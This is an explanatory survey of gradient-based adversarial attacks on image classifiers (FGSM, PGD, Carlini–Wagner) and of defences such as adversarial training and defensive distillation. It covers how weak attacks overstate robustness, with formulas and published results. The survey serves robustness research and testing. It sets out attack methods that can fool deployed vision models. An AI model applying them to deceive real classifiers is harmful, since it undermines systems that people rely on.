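# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers, from FGSM and PGD to newer methods, and whether the older attacks are adequate tests

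## What a gradient-based attack measures

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The change, written δ, is called the perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Gradient-based attacks compute the gradient, which describes how the classifier's output responds to each pixel value, and use it to shift the values in a direction that makes a wrong answer more likely. Researchers use these attacks mainly as tests, and most published claims that a classifier is robust rely on them. The attacks covered here range from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of 2014 and projected gradient descent (PGD) of 2017 to methods from 2026. How far the older ones can be trusted is still an open question.

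Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported adversarial examples in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and found hardly visible ones for every network and sample they studied. On handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made every classification wrong, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits barely readable, left about half the classifications correct.

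Random noise is therefore a poor test of the worst case, because it doesn't search for failures as an attack does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

### The classifier and its gradient

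A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. A classifier is a function that takes such a list, x, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. With C classes, the logits are z₁ to z_C, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest one. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns the logits into probabilities.

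A loss is a single number for how badly the classifier does on an image whose true class is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

L(x, y) = −z_y + log(e^z₁ + … + e^z_C)

A more direct quantity is the margin, the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. The classifier is wrong when the margin is negative. For example, if three classes have logits of 4, 2 and 1 and the first class is the true one, its probability is 0.84, the cross-entropy is 0.17 and the margin is 2.

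The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number that can vary. In training, the image stays fixed and the weights vary, the weights being the internal numbers (often millions) that determine what the function computes. The training program steps down the slope so that the loss falls. An attack reverses the arrangement. It holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the image, and steps up. For CIFAR-10 that gradient, ∇ₓL, has 3,072 entries, and for a small enough perturbation

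L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL · δ

so raising the pixel values with positive slopes and lowering those with negative slopes increases the loss. Computing the slopes requires access to the model's internals, and an attack with such access is a white-box attack.

This procedure has two weak points. First, the approximation holds only near x, and the slope a little further off may be quite different. Second, the loss is a stand-in for what the tester cares about, which is whether the answer is wrong. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) explains that attacks use a smooth loss because a yes-or-no outcome has no slope to follow. The loss can be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. If a perturbation moves the logits in the example above to 4, 3.5 and 3.4, the cross-entropy rises to 0.77 and the answer is still right. Logits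 of 2, 2.1 and −3 give a slightly lower cross-entropy, 0.75, and a wrong answer.

### Norms and the budget

Any image can become any other if the changes are large enough, so a test has to limit them. A norm measures the size of a perturbation, and the budget, ε, is the largest size allowed. Four norms are in common use, and a perturbation that is small in one can be large in another. The table compares two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

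| Norm | What it measures | All 3,072 values change by 8/255 | One value changes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ0 | number of changed values | 3,072 | 1 |

(Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)

The fraction 8/255 comes from the way image files store colour, as whole numbers from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image change at once by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes this budget as the most common setting for CIFAR.

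Anyone who sets a budget assumes that changes of that size do not change an image's true class. This assumption fails when ε is large. Carlini and colleagues note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and that with a budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. They concede that norm limits match real attackers badly, but defend the practice because a model that fails within these narrow limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

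### Two problems to solve

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, set out the two forms that the search can take. A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damage within a given size:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that produces an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the classifier's answer on x + δ differing from y

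In both problems, x + δ must remain a valid image, with every pixel value in the allowed range. For neural networks, an exact solution is usually infeasible to compute, so an attack is a method for approximating one.

Both problems concern d*(x), the distance from an image x to the nearest point of the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the classifier's answer changes. A correctly classified image is safe at budget ε if d*(x) is larger than ε, and true robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and safe. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls the plot of that share against ε the robustness–perturbation curve. A minimum-norm attack estimates the whole curve in one run, since the tester only has to sort the distances. A fixed-budget attack yields one point per run unless the tester searches over budgets for each image. The difference matters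 because which of two models looks more robust can depend on the budget, as Dong and colleagues found when they ran 15 attacks on 16 models.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Anyone can check an adversarial example by feeding it to the classifier and measuring the size of δ. A valid example proves that a perturbation of that size can fool the classifier, however crude the method that found it. A failed search shows only that this method, with these settings, found no adversarial example. Robustness is what Carlini and colleagues call a negative goal, a claim about all possible attacks, including those that nobody has invented.

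Complexity theory formalizes this asymmetry. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) analyze networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given budget is NP-complete, so if one exists, there is evidence of it that can be checked quickly. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, and theorists do not expect such statements always to have short proofs. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier to analyze.

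The images on which an attack succeeds are a subset of those on which some attack could succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Similarly, a minimum-norm attack returns an actual adversarial example, so the measured distance is at least d*(x), the distance from x to the closest adversarial example.

Accuracy on a random sample of unaltered images may be too high or too low, and a larger sample narrows the uncertainty. By contrast, the loss measured under an attack is always biased downwards, in the model's favour, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out. Removing this bias takes a better search for adversarial examples, not more test images. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) recommends running several attacks and keeping the worst result for each image. If two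 attacks each fool the model on 30% of the images, with no overlap, the error rate is 60%, but a table of each attack's average result would show 30%. Even this 60% is only a lower bound on the true error rate.

A gradient-based attack can miss an adversarial example that lies within its budget. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with an input that is a single number, free to move by ε either way. The margin shrinks towards both ends of the interval but becomes negative, meaning the input is misclassified, only at the left. A search that starts to the right of the original input climbs the loss to the right-hand end and stops there, where the classification is still correct. From a random starting point, the search succeeds half the time. Adding a restart, meaning another run from a new random point with the best result kept, raises the chance to 75%. In 3,072 dimensions, many more slopes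 lead to points that are still classified correctly. Some models make the problem worse through gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead the attack, so it fails even though the set of nearby adversarial examples has not shrunk.

The size of the error can be measured on small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used a solver that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. For several classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits, the solver reached one of these two results on every test image, which gives the exact robust accuracy to compare with the figure from PGD. The four networks below share one design, and the budgets are ℓ∞ distances with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

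| Budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

PGD's estimate of the network's robust accuracy was nearly exact at the smallest perturbation budget but almost ten points too high at the largest. PGD was most likely to fail on images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the limit of the budget.

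Attacks can also overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared a strong minimum-norm attack with proven minima on a digit classifier of fewer than 100 hidden units. In the 38 of 90 ℓ∞ cases where the proof finished, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average was 0.038. In many instances, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, a point better than those around it but not the best overall. Pooling attacks helps here as well. Marro and Lombardi combined seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and overestimated the true distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average.

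So the upper bound can be tight. But all these comparisons needed an exact answer, and for a large network the tester normally has only the attack's result.

### Existence, amount and structure

Whether an attack is an adequate test depends on what the test is for. The easiest thing to show is that a model is vulnerable. A single success shows that adversarial examples exist, and a high success rate shows that they are common. For this purpose, an attack's weakness matters only when the attack fails. If a weak attack from 2014 cuts a model's accuracy from 95% to 10%, no later attack can overturn that finding.

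To measure how vulnerable a model is, an attack must come close to the best possible result on nearly every image. If it falls short, it overstates robustness, and this bias may not cancel when two models face the same attack. Suppose the true robust accuracies are 50% and 45%, and the attack overstates the first by one point and the second by ten. The published figures will be 51% and 55%, so the less robust model will rank higher. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a model that passes a suboptimal test may still be easy to fool with a more advanced attack.

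The most demanding purpose of an attack is to learn what adversarial perturbations are like, for instance whether they change a few pixels or all of them, and whether they resemble noise or contain recognisable shapes. Usually a whole region of perturbations within the budget will work, and the attack returns only one point from it, which depends on the attack's starting position, loss, step rule and norm. Even the smallest perturbation may not be unique, as Szegedy and colleagues observed when they defined it, so they took an arbitrary one.

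A two-pixel image shows how the choice of norm affects the result. Suppose the classifier's margin is 1 and falls by 3 for each unit subtracted from the first pixel and by 4 for each unit subtracted from the second. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary subtracts 0.12 from the first pixel and 0.16 from the second, in proportion to the slopes. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts about 0.143 from both. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation subtracts 0.25 from the second pixel and leaves the first alone, while under ℓ0 changing either pixel alone is enough. The classifier and its boundary are the same in every case, but someone who saw only the ℓ1 result might conclude that the model's weakness was confined to one pixel, and someone who saw only the ℓ∞ result might conclude that it was spread evenly over both.

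Real attacks also leave such marks. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, attacked an undefended image classifier with five methods, four of them at four budgets each, and trained a second network to distinguish the resulting 17 kinds of perturbation. This network identified the method and budget correctly 99.4% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Part of the task is easy, because larger budgets leave larger changes and one of the methods adds a visible patch. But two of the methods were compared and produced similar distributions of wrong answers, so the network was probably not just relying on the mistaken class. Much of a perturbation's appearance evidently comes from the algorithm that made it. A stronger attack tightens the bound on robust accuracy but does not remove this dependence, since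 even the exact smallest perturbation is only one point, and which point it is depends on the norm used.

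## FGSM: one gradient step and the claim that networks are too linear

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every pixel value by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a fast replacement for an earlier attack that took too much computation to run repeatedly during training. They also proposed an explanation for why adversarial examples exist. Both the attack and the explanation rely on the assumption that a neural network behaves almost like a linear function of the image over distances as short as the budget.

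### Deriving the step

With g₁ to g_n for the entries of the gradient ∇ₓL, the linear approximation used earlier reads

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_nδ_n

An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so an attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Putting the terms together gives the attack and the rise in loss that it predicts:

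δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

predicted rise = ε(|g₁| + … + |g_n|) = ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* that FGSM solves the linearised problem exactly. If it falls short of the worst perturbation, that is because the loss is not linear. In practice, the attack also clips the result to valid pixel values.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the slopes of the loss with respect to these values have a mean absolute size of 0.02, their absolute values add up to 61.4, and with ε = 8/255 the predicted rise in the loss is about 1.9. That rise would cut the probability of the true class from 0.84 to 0.12, for example. Each value contributes only about 0.0006 on average, but all the contributions have the same sign. With random signs most of them would cancel, and if every slope had size 0.02, the loss would typically change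 by only about 0.035, up or down.

### The argument from linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Others had guessed that the cause was extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting. The argument begins with a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Adding the perturbation ε · sign(w) to the image, where w is the list of weights, changes that sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the change in the output grows in proportion to n. A linear model with enough inputs therefore has adversarial examples even when the change to each pixel is tiny. They showed this on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, a case in which FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. At ε = 0.25, the model's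 error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Extending this to deep networks requires the hypothesis that their design makes them close to linear. Designers favour components such as ReLUs because nearly linear functions are easy to train. They also tune sigmoid networks so that the units, which flatten out at the extremes, mostly operate in their nearly linear range. If the hypothesis holds, a perturbation derived for a linear model should fool a deep network too.

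It did. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, FGSM gave a shallow linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 a convolutional maxout network reached an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. (Neither budget is comparable with 8/255. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them after a change of 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 images had been rescaled.)

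The hypothesis also explained why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, and why the two often predict the same wrong class, which had been hard to account for. If different networks all approximate the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested two simpler models on them. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both got an example wrong, they predicted the same class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only near particular points. They concluded that linear behaviour explained a significant proportion of the shared mistakes, though not all.

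Because FGSM needs only one gradient, it also made adversarial training practical, which means training a model on new adversarial examples generated from its current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on original images and the loss on their FGSM versions equally. The maxout network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. After they had also enlarged the network, its error rate on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to an average of 0.78%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate under FGSM at 86.2% or higher.

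The 89.4% error rate is solid evidence of vulnerability, but the 17.9% is weaker evidence of robustness because the network was tested against the same attack used to train it. Over the next six years, three findings showed how much such a figure can overstate robustness.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the Inception v3 network. They trained one version on FGSM examples and others on examples from a variant that doesn't use the true label. The variant instead uses the gradient to raise the probability of the class the network rates least likely. The table gives accuracy, with budgets in units of 1/255.

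| Trained on | Tested with | Unaltered images | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| least-likely, one step | least-likely, one step | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| least-likely, one step | least-likely, many steps | 77.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| unaltered images only | least-likely, many steps | 78.3% | 23.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The first row cannot measure robustness. The budget always allows an attack to leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a perfect attack can never exceed accuracy on unaltered images. The 88.7% figure is therefore at least 12 points too high.

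Kurakin and colleagues call the cause label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, and a single signed step is simple enough that the network can learn to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues recommended against evaluating robustness with the original FGSM and suggested replacing the true label with the network's predicted class.

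They also re-examined the 2014 MNIST network and found label leaking on only 79 of 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. It had gone unnoticed because accuracy under attack was still lower than accuracy on unaltered digits.

The one-step test was still unreliable after the leak was removed. Accuracy hardly falls in the second row, but in the third, where the attack takes many small steps, it drops to 3.0% at ε = 8, little better than the 1.8% of a network with no adversarial training.

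### Masked gradients

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that the network Kurakin's group had trained on the least-likely variant had developed misleading gradients. They compared it with an ordinary Inception v3 at a budget of 16/256. Both networks misclassify 22.0% of unaltered images.

| Attack | Error rate, ordinary network | Error rate, network trained on one-step attacks |
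|---|---|---|
| one gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| one gradient step, computed on a different network | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Spending half of the budget on a random step before computing the gradient raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. This attack used only one gradient but did better than an attack with two gradient steps, so a random direction was more useful for the first step than the network's own gradient. Perturbations computed on an unrelated network also caused more errors than those computed on the trained network itself. For the ordinary network, perturbations computed from its own gradient worked much better than those computed from another network's.

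The training objective allows this outcome because it rewards a network for having a low loss at the one point that the one-step attack returns. A network can achieve this by being robust, so that no point within the budget has a high loss. It can also bend the loss surface close to each training image, so that the gradient there leads to a harmless point while harmful ones remain elsewhere in the budget. Tramèr and colleagues call this second solution a degenerate minimum. In their measurements, which fit this explanation, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the network trained against the one-step attack. The latter network also had larger gradients, so a flat loss surface does not explain the attack's failure.

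Adding the random step to training did not solve the problem. On MNIST, a network trained this way classified over 90% of images correctly under the randomised one-step attack but only 18.0% under PGD. PGD takes many small signed gradient steps and brings the image back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it.

### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2020 most researchers regarded FGSM as too weak to train on. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM training could work but sometimes failed abruptly. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255 and tested them with PGD, using 50 steps and ten restarts. A classifier trained on plain FGSM was right on 85.18% of unaltered images and 0.00% of attacked ones. When they started each FGSM step from a random point within the perturbation budget, accuracy on attacked images was 44.01%. Training on PGD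 with the same speed-ups gave 50.69%, but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM.

The version with the random start differs from the failed attempt on MNIST in its step size and how it chooses the starting point. Its robustness was also confirmed on an MNIST network small enough to check exactly. At ε = 0.1, an exact solver verified that the network was robust on 96.8% of test images after this FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

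Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. A network trained on FGSM often stays fairly robust for many epochs (passes through the training images), then loses almost all its robustness within one or two. An FGSM test does not reveal the loss. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped suddenly around epoch 13, and at the same time accuracy under FGSM jumped, on both training and test images.

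Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches to observe the collapse. Between one save and the next, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00 (1 means the directions coincide, and 0 means they are perpendicular). Even an attack with several steps could fail to reveal the change. Robust accuracy measured with three steps of 2/255 climbed to 86%.

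Wong and colleagues traced the problem to the narrow range of perturbations used in training. Plain FGSM changes each pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, or leaves it unchanged if the slope is zero, so the network can learn to resist those changes without resisting the ones in between. Consistent with this, the perturbations that PGD found in collapsed networks lay more often in the interior of the budget. A random start fills in the intermediate values. Doubling the step to 16/255, which pushes the perturbations back to the edge of the budget, caused collapse again even with a random start.

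This explains what the network can exploit, and Pan's measurements suggest why training does not correct it. He moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%, so minimizing the loss does almost nothing to move the weights back. Once the gradients are misleading, FGSM perturbations do no harm and the network in effect trains on unaltered images, which is why its accuracy on such images improves.

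### Preventing the collapse

A random start is only a partial cure, and becomes less reliable as the budget grows. Mehouachi and Jabari looked for the cause in the shape of the gradient. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, however small its slope. This matters little if the slopes are of similar size, but if a few large ones dominate, the sign vector points in a very different direction from the gradient. For an image with d values, the cosine of the angle between them is

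cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

This is 1 when all slopes are equally large. If only 300 of 3,072 slopes differ from zero and those are equal, it is 0.31, an angle of about 72 degrees. Mehouachi and Jabari found that gradients became sharply more concentrated at the onset of the collapse. Their remedy replaces the sign step with

δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

with the operations applied to each entry. At q = 1 this is FGSM, and at q = 2 it is a step along the gradient itself. Their method chooses q for each image and raises it when the gradient is concentrated. On ImageNet at 6/255, plain FGSM training left 0.08% accuracy under PGD, training with a random start 16.49%, and the adaptive step 19.79%. At 2/255 plain FGSM did not collapse, and was slightly ahead with 38.21% against 37.94%.

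Lin's thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which includes work first published in 2023, links the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Training on these examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin prevented the collapse by suppressing them. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. Losing these features could be either a cause or a consequence of the collapse.

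*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that plain FGSM training remained stable at 8/255 without any remedy when researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network instead of training one from scratch. Pretraining does not guarantee stability, however, because the ImageNet network that fell to 0.08% had also started from pretrained weights.

No method has solved the problem. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their recent average whenever accuracy under PGD drops by more than eight points. Half of his CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it and none of four collapsed with it, though he notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. One collapsed run kept a high ten-step PGD accuracy on the validation images used to detect collapse.

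### What survives of the linearity claim

The argument that many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in the network's output still holds, and it remains the best short explanation of why adversarial perturbations can be so small in each pixel.

The claim is only roughly true of real networks. If the loss were linear within the budget, FGSM would be the best possible attack, but on ordinary networks it is far from the best. Kurakin and colleagues measured an error rate of 63% to 69% under FGSM on ImageNet, while the iterative least-likely attack fooled the same kind of network more than 99% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.13 between one-step and multi-step perturbations on an ordinary Inception v3. A random first step strengthened the attack on ordinary networks too, which suggests that the loss is generally less smooth close to the image.

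*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the claim directly. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the study computed exactly where the pieces meet along a line through an image. The original image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and there were more pieces along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The study treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation, which goes a little too far. The result rules out the strict version, in which the image and its adversarial example share a single linear piece. But the network's output could still be nearly linear along the FGSM direction, because the number of pieces does not show how sharply the output bends where they meet.

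The causal claim, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, has fared worst. If it were right, more nonlinear networks should be safer, but the networks that Tramèr and colleagues studied had become more curved near the data and remained easy to fool. Pan's network was robust while one-step and multi-step attacks on it pointed in similar directions, and lost its robustness when they diverged. GradAlign makes the loss more linear by penalising differences between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. For networks trained from scratch, this gave robustness more than 10% higher than plain FGSM training.

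There is no contradiction, because the predicted rise is ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, so a locally linear loss is dangerous only if its slopes are large. Large slopes in many dimensions make a network easy to attack, and linearity mainly makes the attack easy to compute. With a mean absolute slope of 0.001 instead of 0.02, the rise in the CIFAR-10 example would be about 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear one, can be almost constant around each training image and still separate the classes.

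### FGSM in 2026

Researchers still use FGSM widely, mostly citing its speed and simplicity. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), which includes an MNIST experiment, describes it as interpretable and computationally light, which makes it well suited to teaching and benchmarks. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) applies it to a model that reads medical scans, calls it fast and effective, and adds a minimum-norm attack as a complement. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) uses it alongside PGD and random noise. *SORA* (2026) keeps plain FGSM training as a baseline because it is known to collapse.

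FGSM's speed is a good reason to use it in training, where the attack runs on every batch, but a weaker reason to use it in a test that runs only once. Including FGSM in a test does little harm if the test also includes a stronger attack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) runs FGSM and PGD over the same range of budgets on three image datasets, so readers can see any gap between the two attacks' results.

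Using FGSM for both the training examples and the main test is riskier. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) makes FGSM its primary gradient-based test of clinical models, on the grounds that it takes about as much computation as one forward and backward pass and is the most widely used method. The study reports that its hardened models, which were trained on FGSM perturbations, resist FGSM better than undefended ones. It cautions that FGSM robustness is not the complete picture. But both real robustness and catastrophic overfitting would improve resistance to FGSM. Distinguishing them need not take much computation, since Wong and colleagues could usually detect catastrophic overfitting with five steps of PGD on a single batch.

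## The Carlini–Wagner attack on defensive distillation

Training on FGSM examples can spoil the gradients that an attack relies on. Defensive distillation, introduced in 2015, had the same effect without training on adversarial examples, and for about a year it appeared to stop the attacks that researchers tried on it.

### The defence

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network, by training a smaller one to reproduce its probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, gave both networks the same size and used the procedure to make the second one harder to fool. Their method adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax, which is the function that turns logits into probabilities:

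p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_C/T))

A temperature of T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax formula, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. The defender then trains a second network at the same temperature, using these probabilities instead of the labels, and sets T back to 1 before using the second network on new images.

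Papernot and colleagues expected the probabilities to carry useful information. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", which should discourage the second network from fitting single labels too tightly. They also showed that, for fixed logits, the slopes of the probabilities shrink as T rises. They suspected that this lower sensitivity would remain in the weights after T returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

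Papernot et al. tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to pick a few pixels and changes each one by a large amount. They ran the attack on 100 images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn and changing at most 112 values per attempt. The table gives the success rates.

| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
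|---|---|---|
| no distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 points but made the gradients almost disappear. At T = 100, their mean size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. They acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal against any model. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) added a test with FGSM. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 88.03% to less than 1.5%.

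### Why the attacks failed

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the failures to the size of the logits. The argument about shrinking slopes works only if the logits stay fixed, but training changes them. A network trained at T = 100 can lower its loss only by giving confident answers after the division by 100, so it learns logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When T is set back to 1, the division by 100 no longer offsets this growth.

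Two logits are enough to show the effect on cross-entropy, when the first class is the true one.

| | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3 and 1 | 300 and 100 |
| Predicted class | first | first |
| Margin | 2 | 200 |
| Probability of the second class | 0.119 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Slope of the loss per unit of margin | −0.119 | −1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |

The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the last slope as zero. The gradient with respect to each pixel has this slope as a factor, so it becomes zero too. Multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't change which one is larger, so the decision boundary stays where it was and adversarial examples are as close as before. But because the probabilities have saturated, the gradient no longer indicates how to change the pixels to reach them.

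Using logits instead of probabilities avoids saturation, but JSMA still failed because it gives equal weight to changes in every logit, including those of classes that have no chance of being predicted. If changing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack does not change the pixel, even though the second increase has no effect on the prediction. Larger logits make this problem worse.

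Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. They also changed the formula for ranking pixels and searched single pixels instead of pairs. The repaired attack reached its target class on 96.4% of attempts against a distilled MNIST network, changing 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but the results provide no evidence that distillation helped.

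### From L-BFGS to a new attack

A month later Carlini and Wagner published a more general attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It builds on the L-BFGS attack, with which Szegedy and colleagues had found their adversarial examples in 2013. That attack chooses a target class t and looks for a small perturbation that makes the network predict it:

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), with every pixel value between 0 and 1

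Here L is the cross-entropy for the target class, and c sets the balance between a small perturbation and a low loss. The attack uses L-BFGS, an optimisation algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients, to solve the problem for a series of values of c. The method would be exact for a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, but it is approximate for a neural network.

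Carlini and Wagner kept the target class, the penalised objective and the search over c. They replaced the loss:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(largest logit other than z_t(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ)

With the confidence parameter κ at 0, f is positive while another class has a higher logit than the target and reaches zero when the target's logit matches the highest of the others. After that, the attack only has to reduce the size of the perturbation. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 20. An attacker who will accept any wrong class can replace the difference of logits with the true class's margin over the highest other logit.

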